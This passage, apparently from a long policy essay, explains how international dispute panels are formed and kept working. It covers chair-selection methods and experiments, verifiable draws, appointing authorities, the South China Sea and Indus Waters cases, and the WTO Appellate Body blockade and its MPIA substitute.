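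If both sides are honest, strike-and-rank picks a chair who is no lower than the middle of either side's ranking, and no other candidate would have been better for both. In the example, both sides would strike the diplomat and the minister, and the judge and the professor would tie. But each side has a reason to cheat. A could strike the professor instead of the diplomat, leaving the judge as the clear winner. If B likewise struck the judge, the engineer would become chair, although both sides would have preferred either the judge or the professor.

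Economists call an outcome efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without hurting the other. De Clippel and colleagues proved that when both sides choose simultaneously and act strategically, no method can guarantee an efficient outcome with a chair whom each side ranks in the middle or higher. They also found that shortlisting is the only two-step method with turns that can guarantee this whichever side goes first. One side picks three of the five names, and the other chooses the chair from those three.

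The side that goes second can always get one of its top three, because any three names must include at least one of them. The side that goes first should shortlist the person it likes best among the other side's top three, plus the two people the other side likes least. A would therefore shortlist the judge, the diplomat and the minister, and B would choose the judge. If B went first, the professor would win. A coin toss can give each side an equal chance of going first, and whichever side does, both get one of their two favourites.

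The proof assumes that each side knows the other's ranking. Governments can learn a lot from candidates' past rulings and writings, but they may misjudge what matters to an opponent. If A misjudges B's opinion of the diplomat, B could choose the diplomat, who is A's fourth choice.

### Do people use these methods as the theory predicts?

De Clippel and colleagues tested both methods on 158 undergraduates at New York University. Seventy used strike-and-rank and 88 used shortlisting, in 40 rounds with changing partners. Each student earned between nothing and $1 per round, depending on which of five options the pair ended up with. The researchers varied how far the partners' interests conflicted.

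Under strike-and-rank, at most half of the students' choices were honest, and in one of the four situations only 26% were. Most of the dishonest choices look deliberate. The students changed their strikes according to what their partners wanted, and in three of the four situations about half or more of the dishonest choices were a best reply to an honest partner.

The table shows how often outcomes were poor, meaning that both students could have done better with another option or one of them got their fourth or fifth choice.

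| How the partners ranked the five options | Strike-and-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly opposite orders | 27% | 18% |
| The same, except for the order of the top two | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, but both put the same option second | 12% | 11% |
| Partly overlapping, with one side's favourite last on the other's list | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every situation, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. The gains in money were modest. For example, when the partners disagreed only about the top two, shortlisting raised their average joint earnings from $1.67 to $1.72.

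The first row is the most relevant to hostile governments, and there shortlisting's advantage disappeared with practice. Among students who met this situation late in the session, poor outcomes fell to 11% under strike-and-rank and 13% under shortlisting. If A and B want exactly opposite things and have experienced lawyers, either method should lead them to the middle candidate. When interests overlapped, shortlisting kept its advantage even after practice. In the last row, 24% of strike-and-rank outcomes late in the session still left one student with a fourth or fifth choice, compared with 6% under shortlisting.

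Retaliation against selfish shortlists seems to explain the third row. The student who went first could include the compromise that both students ranked second, or offer only their own favourite and two options that were bad for everyone. Some partners responded to the selfish shortlist by choosing one of the bad options, which cost both students money. Almost nobody did this when no compromise had been available, so the researchers concluded that the partners were punishing greed. Many students going first seem to have expected this, since 42% included the compromise. Later experiments found a similar problem in other methods in which people take turns. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening reported in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) that people retaliated against partners who had used an arbitration clause legitimately.

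A government might choose a bad chair for more calculated reasons. Unlike the students, B could gain from a slow or incompetent arbitrator. If A padded its shortlist with someone too busy to serve, B might choose that person. Everyone on the list should therefore confirm that they are qualified and available before the striking or shortlisting begins.

Some evidence also comes from real disputes. New Jersey's Public Employment Relations Commission, which handles disputes between public employers and unions, used strike-and-rank from 1985 to 1996. Employers and unions often struck the same people, so their interests were not completely opposed. Researchers also found 249 instances in which an employer saw the same two arbitrators in two separate cases and neither had been selected in between. In about a third of these, the employer reversed its ranking of them. The reversals may have been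 strategic, but an employer could also have learned something new about an arbitrator or wanted different skills for a different case.

De Clippel and colleagues did not test alternate striking in this experiment, and they knew of no agency that used shortlisting. Alternate striking may be the better choice for governments that distrust each other, because it is easier to explain to a parliament and each side can see how it avoided the people it feared most. Shortlisting is quicker, with two steps instead of four, but a government that had to choose from its accuser's shortlist might complain that it never had a real choice.

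### Making sure the draw happens and is fair

A respondent may fail to turn up for a draw. Falls points out that the CPTPP has no instructions for what to do if one side refuses to take part in its final draw for the chair. The Jay Treaty had a similar weakness, because the commissioners had to hold the draw with both sides' members present. A single clause can prevent this problem. Under the Withdrawal Agreement, representatives of the EU and the United Kingdom have the right to watch the draw, but the Secretary-General can hold it without them. In the poultry dispute, the chair of the joint trade committee likewise drew the panel's chair by lot within a week of the EU's second request.

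A losing government may also claim that someone rigged the draw. The result alone can't settle this, since the United States had an even chance of winning the corn draw. Both sides therefore need to be able to check the method. If they meet in person, they can confirm that the slips of paper are identical and watch a neutral official pick one.

The two governments can also draw lots remotely without trusting anyone. Each secretly picks a very long random number and sends the other a digital fingerprint of it, a code that is easy to compute from the number but practically impossible to reverse. After exchanging fingerprints, they reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its fingerprint. They then add the two numbers and divide by the number of candidates, and the remainder determines the chair. With five candidates numbered 0 to 4, a total of 28 leaves a remainder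 of 3, so candidate 3 becomes chair. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit to its number before seeing the other's.

This method's one weakness is that whoever reveals second can work out the result first and refuse to reveal if they dislike it. The treaty would need a penalty for that, such as letting the other side choose from the list. Alternatively, the governments could use the winning numbers from a third country's public lottery on a date fixed in advance, so that neither would have to do anything on the day. They would have to number the candidates before the lottery, because if B's officials could write the numbered list afterwards, they could put their preferred candidate next to the winning number.

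## Who should appoint when a party refuses?

A draw needs candidates to choose from, so if a government refuses to name any, someone else has to make the appointment. The USMCA and the CPTPP let the complainant fill the empty seat. Other treaties give the job to an appointing authority, either an official under the agreement or the head of an outside institution.

### Officials inside the agreement

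If an official within the agreement's own institutions makes the appointment, that official may work for the respondent. Many agreements give this power to the chair of the joint committee that runs them, and the post often rotates between the parties. South Korea and Chile take turns chairing their committee, and the EU and its southern African partners swap every year. If party B holds the chair when party A complains, A must ask one of B's officials to fill the seat that B has left empty. Falls points out that the official may refuse. A could wait for its own turn in the chair, but under a yearly rotation that might take most of a year.

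Sharing the appointing role between two co-chairs can also let a party block a panel. CETA's joint committee has one co-chair from Canada and one from the EU, and it decides by mutual consent. Under the treaty, "the chair" must draw the missing panelists by lot, but neither the treaty nor the committee's rules of procedure make clear whether one co-chair can hold the draw alone. If both must agree, the respondent's co-chair can stop the panel by withholding consent, so a default rule that copes well with a missing roster could still fail at the draw.

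Under the EU's agreement with Japan, if the respondent appoints nobody, the complainant's co-chair picks a panelist from the roster. If the two sides cannot agree on who will chair the panel, the same co-chair draws a name by lot from a separate roster. Falls recommends this rule for any treaty that relies on an internal authority, because the complainant never needs the respondent's help. But the complainant's own official would choose the respondent's panelist, and only the draw for the chair would limit the complainant's influence.

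A permanent secretariat is a more neutral appointer within the treaty's own institutions. The Secretary-General of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, can appoint panelists, and so can the secretariat of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. But a treaty between two states may have no such office, and NAFTA had none either, as Mexico found in the sugar dispute.

### Outside institutions

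Outside appointing authorities differ most in how sure a complainant can be that they will act. The WTO's Director-General regularly appoints panelists in WTO disputes, and several Asian and Pacific trade agreements also name the Director-General as their appointing authority. But one current and one former senior WTO official told Falls in 2022 that no Director-General had ever appointed a panel under a regional agreement or said publicly whether they would.

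The President of the International Court of Justice sometimes appoints panelists, but the Court does not publish how often. Its statute and rules do not provide for this work. The Court advises governments to consult the President before they write the role into a treaty, and the President can decline if the task would interfere with the Court's cases.

The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) routinely appoints panelists. The Secretary-General checks that the documents appear to give the office the power to act, then follows the treaty's procedure and time limits. Falls counts over 800 requests since 1981 and has little doubt that the office would act promptly on a proper request.

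That record is good evidence that the office will appoint someone, but weaker evidence that a government will accept the choice. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Spotlight on the PCA's Appointing Authority Activities* (2019), only 34% of requests asked the Secretary-General to act as the appointing authority. The other 66% asked the office to name or replace an appointing authority. In June 2026 the court was administering only seven arbitrations between states, compared with 191 under investment treaties, investment laws and contracts, according to its press release *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

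The same figures show that Algeria's tactic is common. Of the requests to appoint an arbitrator since 2005, 54% concerned the second arbitrator, whom the respondent normally appoints, and only 20% concerned the chair. A treaty that names an authority to appoint only the chair therefore does not address the more common problem.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Appointing Authority* explains that the Secretary-General can also appoint arbitrators who are not on the organisation's lists. A lapsed list therefore cannot stop the process the way NAFTA's did. However, B cannot know in advance who might judge it, and a government worried about secrets in its data centres may want to know.

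RCEP, a trade agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific states that include China and Japan, names a backup appointing authority. The WTO's Director-General appoints first, but if he or she fails to act, a party can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to appoint instead. Falls found no other trade agreement with this safeguard. It adds one sentence to the treaty and protects the complainant if the first authority refuses, falls ill or decides that the dispute is too political.

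A reserve also needs a deadline, because an authority can stall without refusing. Under the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, a party can ask for a replacement if the authority has not appointed an arbitrator within 30 days, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Designation of Appointing Authority*.

### China and the South China Sea

In January 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, over China's claims in the South China Sea. The convention provides for a panel of five, with one panelist appointed by each side and the other three chosen by agreement between them. If either side does not appoint its panelist, or the two cannot agree on the others, the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, makes the missing appointments.

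The Philippines appointed Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge. China rejected the case in February and appointed nobody. The tribunal's President, Shunji Yanai of Japan, appointed a Polish judge, Stanislaw Pawlak, to China's seat in March and filled the other three seats in April. One of those three appointees, Chris Pinto of Sri Lanka, whose wife was Filipino, soon stepped down. Yanai replaced him in June, which completed the panel five months after the complaint. None of the EU's three trade panels formed as fast, although both sides eventually took part in those disputes.

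China objected to Yanai himself. The day after the final award, Chinese vice foreign minister Liu Zhenmin told reporters that Yanai had shaped the panel. He pointed out that Yanai had led a group that advised the Japanese prime minister on loosening the legal limits on Japan's armed forces. Liu also complained that four of the five panelists were Europeans and that the fifth, Thomas Mensah of Ghana, had long lived in Europe.

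The complaint about Yanai had some merit, because Japan has its own island dispute with China. The convention would have required him to step aside for the next most senior judge only if he had been Chinese or Filipino. Negotiators could extend such a rule to citizens of any state that has a similar dispute with a party. The broader rule would probably have changed little in this case, though. China had refused to take part before Yanai appointed anyone, so his nationality cannot explain the refusal. By staying away, China also gave up its right to choose one panelist and to help choose three more.

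In July 2016 the panel ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. It also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights, for example by building an artificial island in the Philippine exclusive economic zone. China declared the award void, kept its artificial islands and went on equipping them for military use.

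China did let Filipino boats fish again at Scarborough Shoal from October 2016, after President Rodrigo Duterte had set the award aside to improve relations with Beijing. That looks more like a bargain than obedience to a ruling, although the award may have given Duterte leverage. The United States endorsed the main findings in 2020, and later Philippine governments relied on them. But Chinese and Philippine vessels have clashed repeatedly since 2023, so ten years of diplomatic support have not made China comply.

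### India, Pakistan and the World Bank

In a dispute between India and Pakistan, the appointing authority delayed the panel. The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives India the water of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but the treaty limits the plants' design. Pakistan argues that two plants in Indian-controlled Kashmir, Kishenganga and Ratle, exceed those limits.

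Disagreements go first to a commission with one member from each country. If the two members cannot agree, the disagreement can go to a neutral expert or to a seven-member panel of lawyers and engineers, which the treaty calls a court of arbitration. The expert is an engineer who decides questions from a technical list. The panel can also decide what the treaty means. While the expert is dealing with a question, neither country can take it through the steps that lead to a panel.

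Pakistan asked for a panel on 19 August 2016, and India asked for a neutral expert on 4 October. India had reason to prefer the expert, whose decision would cover two plants, while a panel could set rules for every plant India might build on those rivers.

The Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) describes how the panel then formed. Each country could appoint two of the seven members. If they could not agree on the other three (a chair, an engineer and an international lawyer), a draw would decide which outside official chose each one. India appointed nobody and ignored the draw, but the treaty allowed the World Bank's president to nominate someone to hold it. On 10 November the Bank's general counsel drew the lots, which assigned the choice of chair to the Bank's president, the engineer to the head of Imperial College London, and the lawyer to the Chief Justice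 of the United States.

A month later, the Bank paused the appointment of both the neutral expert and the panel's chair because two proceedings on the same plants might reach contradictory results and endanger the treaty (World Bank, 2016). Its president hoped the countries would agree on a way forward by the end of January 2017, but they did not, and the pause lasted until March 2022. Pakistan protested. India saw the pause as a success, according to Dialogue Earth's *Pregnant pause on Indus Waters Treaty*.

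India's refusal to take part delayed the draw by less than three months, because the treaty had a default rule for each step. The Bank's caution then added more than five years. By then one of Pakistan's two panelists had too many other commitments to serve, so Pakistan had to replace him. The panel formed in October 2022, over six years after the request, and the Bank appointed the neutral expert, Michel Lino, that month.

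The Bank was right that two bodies might contradict each other, but the pause did not remove that risk, since the Bank eventually appointed both. Its authority to pause is also doubtful. A press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as the panel's secretariat, describes the Bank's role as "essentially ministerial", meaning that it carries out set steps and does not judge whether they are wise. A reserve appointing authority like RCEP's, with a deadline, might have given Pakistan another body to turn to.

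Nobody filled India's two seats on the seven-member panel. The panel can work with the three neutral members, whom outsiders appoint, and any two others, and four signatures are enough for an award. The peace treaty commissions stopped in 1950 because they lacked this kind of clause. The clause means that no outsider has to choose members for India, but it leaves the panel with two members appointed by Pakistan and none by India. The three neutral members are still a majority of the five present. On a panel of three, an empty seat would leave only the chair and the complainant's panelist, so a small panel needs someone to fill that seat.

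### India's refusal

In December 2022 India told the World Bank in a letter that it did not recognise the panel. The panel treated the letter as a set of six objections and rejected them all in July 2023. It reasoned that a government cannot invalidate a panel by deciding for itself that the panel is invalid and then staying away. In an earlier case about Kishenganga, between 2010 and 2013, India had also questioned the panel's authority, but it had appointed two members and argued the point before the panel.

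Saxena (2023), a former Indian member of the joint commission, called the ruling flawed in *Indus Waters Treaty 1960*. *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues more fully that the treaty never allowed two bodies to consider the same engineering questions at once, and that a panel cannot create India's consent by ruling on its own powers. The treaty's text gives this view some support, but no expert was dealing with the question when Pakistan asked for a panel.

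In 2023 India also asked Pakistan to amend the treaty to keep third parties out of their disputes, according to a Reuters report that Dawn cited. But India kept working with the neutral expert, Lino, who found in January 2025 that he could decide the points India had put to him.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It then asked Lino, the neutral expert, to suspend his work. He refused, because granting the request would let one side stop and restart the case whenever it liked. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) reports that India withdrew and that Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna without it in November.

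India's withdrawal from Lino's case is more informative about outside appointment than its boycott of the panel. India had asked for a neutral expert, the Bank had consulted both countries before choosing Lino, and he had ruled in India's favour on the extent of his powers. India still withdrew once its relations with Pakistan collapsed. A well-chosen appointing authority can remove one reason for a government to refuse to take part, but the government may have other reasons.

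The panel has kept issuing rulings. In August 2025 it held that India must generally let the western rivers flow to Pakistan and that the exceptions for hydroelectric plants are narrow. In May 2026 it ruled unanimously on how to calculate the amount of water a plant may store. India called the panel's decisions null and void, according to The Express Tribune's *Arbitration court upholds Pakistan's stance on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). China had used the same phrase ten years earlier.

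On 31 August 2026 the panel ruled that the treaty was still in force and that neither country could suspend it alone. Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* explains that the panel did not decide whether Pakistan was behind the attack. It found that even if Pakistan was, this would not be a serious breach of a treaty about water. The panel also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's final decision, due in July 2027. It rejected two other measures Pakistan wanted.

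India rejected the ruling the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the panel's pronouncements would have no effect on India's projects, "now or in the future" (quoted in Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*).

### Is a panel worth having without the respondent?

Supporters of such panels argue that an absent government still loses something, and international law supports them. When the United States withdrew from a case that Nicaragua had brought in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice held that an absent state remains a party and is bound by the judgment. Other governments can then cite a ruling by neutral judges instead of choosing between two countries' accusations.

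The Indus awards may also influence the outcome of a case that India itself began. In that case, Lino invited both countries to comment on the panel's August 2025 award and later scheduled further submissions on water storage.

A government that refuses to take part in a case sometimes still pays. Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty* lists a Dutch case against Russia among those that went ahead without the respondent. The case was over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag that Russia had seized in 2013. The panel ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia settled for €2.7 million. The sum was small for a state, and Russia had already released the ship and its crew, so the case is weak evidence of what a state would do in a dispute over security or territory.

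Critics reply that each ignored ruling makes the next one easier to ignore, and that powerful states will leave a system that judges them in their absence. The best evidence for the second claim is that the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority in 1985, after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's case. India's attempt to remove third parties from the Indus treaty also supports it. But China has remained in the law of the sea convention, and India cited the Kashmir attack, not the panel's rulings, as its reason for suspending the Indus treaty.

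A panel does not always rule against an absent government. According to the Hindustan Times article, Turkey stayed away from a case about the Aegean Sea, and the International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction. Judges have to check their jurisdiction with particular care when nobody is there to challenge it.

The more serious difficulty is getting evidence. In April 2025 Lino told India to send him an updated construction schedule for Ratle. By January 2026 India had not sent it, so he had to rely on a schedule from February 2025 and on press reports that he found vague and contradictory. He had already warned that India might finish the relevant concrete work before he reached a decision, though it might then have to modify what it had built.

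When the respondent refuses to take part, it is much easier for a panel to interpret the treaty than to find out what the respondent has done. The South China Sea and Indus panels mostly interpreted treaties, and they could study artificial islands in satellite images and dams in plans that India had already shared. In the data centre dispute, a panel could decide without B what counts as a training run. To decide whether B had carried one out, it would need computing records that B might be alone in holding, unless inspectors had collected them before the dispute began. The treaty could let the panel draw an unfavourable conclusion when a government withholds records it has promised to keep, but other governments would find that conclusion less persuasive than the records themselves.

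On balance, a treaty should let the panel proceed, because otherwise every respondent would have a veto. The complainant can still decide how much to emphasize the ruling. The Philippines played down its award against China for several years while it sought better relations, then invoked it again when relations worsened.

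## Can a body that already sits be brought to a halt?

With a standing body, B could not have stopped the data centre case by refusing to appoint anyone. But the judges' terms would eventually end, and if every successor needed B's consent, B could object to each candidate until too few judges were left to hear a case. This would block every dispute under the agreement, including those between other members.

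The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has heard no appeals since 2019.

### How the Appellate Body emptied

The seven members of the WTO's Appellate Body served four-year terms, which governments could renew once. WTO panels form by negative consensus, meaning they go ahead unless every government objects, but appointments to the Appellate Body need ordinary consensus, so a single government can block them.

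At first the United States objected only to particular individuals. Lester recounts that in 2011 it declined to nominate its own Jennifer Hillman, who later sat on the USMCA solar panel, for a second term. In 2016 it opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. Under President Trump it began to object to every appointment. Members' terms ran out one after another from June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member remained, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a paper from Japan's trade ministry. That member's term ended a year later.

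A blockade like this takes a predictable amount of time to halt a body. If seven members serve evenly spaced four-year terms, one term ends about every seven months. A body that needs three members stops at the fifth vacancy, about two years and three months after the first. The Appellate Body lasted about two and a half years. With nine-year terms it would have lasted just over five years, longer than a presidential term, but it would still have stopped because the Biden administration kept up the blockade.

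Other members could in theory have tried to appoint judges by majority vote. Biswas cites the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who thought this unlikely for political reasons. Outvoting the United States might have filled the seats, but it could also have driven out the WTO's most powerful member.

Governments have also halted a court by acting together. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled in favor of white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. Zimbabwe refused to comply and attacked the tribunal's authority. In 2010 and 2011 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal and declined to reappoint or replace its judges, so it stopped hearing cases.

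### The American complaints and the replies

The United States says that the Appellate Body exceeded the limits governments had set for it. Its main objections, as Lester lists them, are that the judges took longer than the 90 days allowed for an appeal, reviewed facts when they should have considered only law, gave opinions on questions that did not need answering, and treated their own past rulings as binding. The United States also thought that they read the rules against discrimination too broadly and deferred too little to national authorities that impose anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad below their normal price.

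One such dispute was about zeroing, a way of calculating those duties. Suppose a foreign company sells one machine in the United States for $10 less than at home and another for $10 more. On average there is no dumping. Zeroing counts the second difference as zero, so the company appears to be dumping and the United States can charge a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against American uses of the method, and the United States replied that the judges had invented a prohibition the treaty did not contain.

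Some of these complaints have a basis. Kaushik and Mann, two Indian trade specialists, say in *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System* that the judges followed the standard rules for interpreting treaties, but that the WTO's texts leave open how far an appeal may go into facts and how far judges may fill gaps. Governments also had few ways to correct a ruling they disliked. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation of an agreement, but this takes the support of three quarters of them, and a government that has just lost a case can't count on getting it.

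Other governments tried to meet the objections. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles to do this, but the United States did not accept the draft. Lester also notes that in the early years the United States praised some rulings that other members considered overreach, such as the decision to accept written arguments from outsiders.

The argument has barely changed since. On 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused and pointed again to the 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 that it had presented in October. Colombia answered that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise and that talks about reform do not suspend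 it. Colombia seems right on that point. The blockade stopped sound appeal rulings as well as disputed ones, and it did so for countries that had no part in the quarrel.

### Counting appeals into the void

Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 WTO panel reports from 2020 to the end of 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals, so the rulings did not take effect. Three of the 25 reports came from disputes in which both sides had already agreed to a substitute for the Appellate Body. Governments therefore blocked 18 of the 22 reports for which this tactic was readily available.

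Respondents filed 17 of the 18 appeals. The United States filed eight of the appeals and India three. A respondent that loses can cancel the result by appealing, but a complainant that loses gains nothing from an appeal that nobody will hear. Pahis concludes that the empty bench favours respondents whichever way a panel rules.

By September 2026, the number of appeals to the non-functioning Appellate Body had reached 25, four of them from the past year, according to the WTO's director of legal affairs (Mail & Guardian, 2026, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*). Other published counts exceed 30, perhaps because they include appeals that were already waiting when the body stopped working. The United States added an appeal in February 2026, over a ruling on its clean energy tax credits, on the same day that it blocked appointments to the body for the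 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

Brazil may soon face the same tactic. At the November meeting it asked for a panel on new American tariffs, and the United States objected. The United States can do that only once, so Brazil should get its panel if it asks again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

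Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, disputes that the system has stopped working. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began, or about eight a year, compared with an average of 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years. Pahis thinks the risk of winning a worthless ruling almost certainly explains part of the decline, though 14 of the 22 complaints from 2020 to 2022 involved at least one government outside the substitute arrangement. Some complainants evidently think a panel's opinion is worth having even if the loser can stop it from taking effect.

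### A substitute for the willing

In April 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and 16 other WTO members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. They relied on a clause in the WTO's rules that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. MPIA members promise to send their appeals to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them.

The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) sets out how appeal arbitrators are chosen. Each participating member may nominate one person. A committee of the Director-General and the chairs of five WTO bodies checks the candidates' qualifications, and the participating members then choose a pool of ten by consensus. Three of the ten hear each appeal. They are chosen by rotation with an element of chance, as in the Appellate Body, so neither side picks its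 judges. Two citizens of the same WTO member cannot hear the same case.

The timing of consent matters most. Two governments in a dispute are supposed to sign an appeal agreement within 60 days of the panel's creation, before either knows who will win. Later, a party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work before the report goes to the whole WTO, and then has 20 days to file. Both sides have agreed in advance not to use the Appellate Body if nobody files, so the panel's report can then take effect. The arbitrators have 90 days to rule and can take longer only if both parties agree.

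The arrangement's text records only that members "indicate their intention" to sign these agreements, so a member could refuse to sign one when a dispute arises. Members can also leave the arrangement by sending a notice, though any appeal agreement they have already signed stays in force.

The WTO arbitration scheme has grown from 19 to 62 members, partly because the newer figure counts the EU's 27 countries separately. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* put the members' share of world trade at 60.4%. Japan and the United Kingdom have joined, but the United States, India and Indonesia have not. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU says it repeatedly offered Indonesia appeal arbitration in a dispute over raw materials. Indonesia instead appealed to the WTO's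 Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

These procedures have produced three awards. The first, in July 2022, concerned Turkish rules on medicines. Turkey was not a member, so it and the EU agreed on a special panel with at least one former Appellate Body judge and at least one arbitrator from the pool. The second, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In the third, the EU challenged Chinese courts' restrictions on patent lawsuits abroad. The arbitrators ruled on 21 July 2025, less than three months after the WTO circulated the appeal, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China*.

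All three panels met the 90-day limit, so at least one American complaint was fixable. Lester wondered in 2020 whether a less permanent body might attract the United States, but the MPIA has not done so. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, a guest post from April 2026, reports that Washington accuses the MPIA of the same overreach as the Appellate Body, and that India objects to a club that bypasses the WTO's consensus. Kaushik and Mann add that the MPIA's success could make governments less eager to restore the Appellate Body.

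Three appeals are too few to judge the quality of the rulings, but the arrangement's effect on losing governments is more informative. Pahis found that when the parties had agreed to arbitration, losing respondents appealed in only two of five disputes. That sample is also small, but governments appealed less when arbitrators would hear the appeal, which suggests that many appeals into the void were attempts to escape a ruling.

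The MPIA also depends on consensus to renew its pool. In June 2025 a draw picked five of the ten arbitrators for replacement, and the members reappointed one of them and agreed on four new people (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *MPIA Update*, 2025). One member could have blocked that agreement, but the text gives arbitrators no fixed terms, so the old pool would apparently have stayed in place. The kind of deadlock that emptied the Appellate Body would leave the MPIA with the same ten people, and eight would have to resign or die before fewer than three were left.

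Some governments rely on threats instead. The EU, Brazil and the United Kingdom have laws that let them retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which stopped working in December 2019. Others have promised each other not to appeal in a particular dispute. The United States made such a promise to South Korea in February 2020.

### Reform after the 2026 conference

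WTO trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and ended the meeting without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). According to the chair's summary, quoted by Third World Network, work on dispute settlement would advance "when conditions are ripe and all are ready to engage".

Talks had resumed by June, when *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reported the 98th American refusal. In October members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals and therefore the blockade's effect. In November they discussed poorer countries' access to the system. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on substance in the WTO's reform talks by early October, and attributed this to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and tariffs.

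Final panel reports would be quick and hard to block, but they would remove the check on bad rulings that governments wanted when they made adoption automatic. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and former Appellate Body member Peter Van den Bossche (2025) conclude that many of the changes under discussion would weaken appellate review. They expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years.

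### Walkouts, challenges and unpaid bills

A government can also obstruct a panel whose seats are full. Its appointee can resign or stop attending, as the American commissioners did under the Jay Treaty. The government can keep challenging the other members or refuse to pay.

Tribunals have often carried on after losing a member. In 1939 the German member of a German-American claims commission withdrew as the commission prepared to rule on wartime sabotage, including the 1916 explosion of a munitions depot in New York Harbor. The other two members, both Americans, held that one government could not end the case this way and found Germany responsible. In 1999, before a hearing, Indonesian officials met Indonesia's appointed arbitrator at Amsterdam's airport and took him back to Jakarta. Jan Paulsson, the critic of party appointments, chaired that panel and finished the case with the remaining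 member.

Some arbitration rules now make it harder to halt a panel by withdrawing a member. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules let the other members of a three- or five-person panel continue without an absent colleague, after considering the stage of the case and the reasons for the absence. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, deters resignations by taking the choice of replacement away from the party. If a party's appointee resigns without the other members' consent, an outside official chooses the replacement.

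Replacing a member who resigns keeps the panel complete, but the new member needs time to catch up and might resign too. Continuing without a replacement is faster and better suited to a late walkout, when the departing member has already heard the evidence, though it works less well on a panel of three than on a larger one.

A walkout can also follow real misconduct. In 2015 newspapers published recordings in which Slovenia's appointee in a border case against Croatia discussed the panel's private deliberations with a Slovenian official. He and Croatia's appointee both resigned, and Croatia declared the arbitration over. The chair eventually filled both seats with people from Norway and Switzerland. The new panel decided that it could still reach a fair result and ruled in 2017, but Croatia has never accepted the award.

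Governments need some right to challenge a biased panelist, but a party could use that right to stall a case, depending on who decides the challenge and whether the case waits for the decision. At ICSID, a challenge normally suspends the case until someone rules on it, which gives a party that wants delay a reason to file. A short deadline, an outside decision-maker and a rule that work continues in the meantime would remove most of that benefit.

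Governments can also obstruct a sitting body by withholding money. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until members agreed to sharp limits on spending for the Appellate Body. Lester reported early signs that the United States would also object to WTO staff helping the MPIA's arbitrators, although Pahis found that legal advisers from the WTO's secretariat did assist in the first two appeals. When China refused to pay its share of the costs in the South China Sea case, the Philippines paid both shares, which a poorer complainant might not be able to do. A treaty could avoid this problem by collecting several years' funding in advance.

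### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal survived nearly all of these tactics, even though the two governments had no diplomatic relations. They created it in January 1981 as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It sits in The Hague and hears claims by each country's citizens against the other government, and claims between the two governments.

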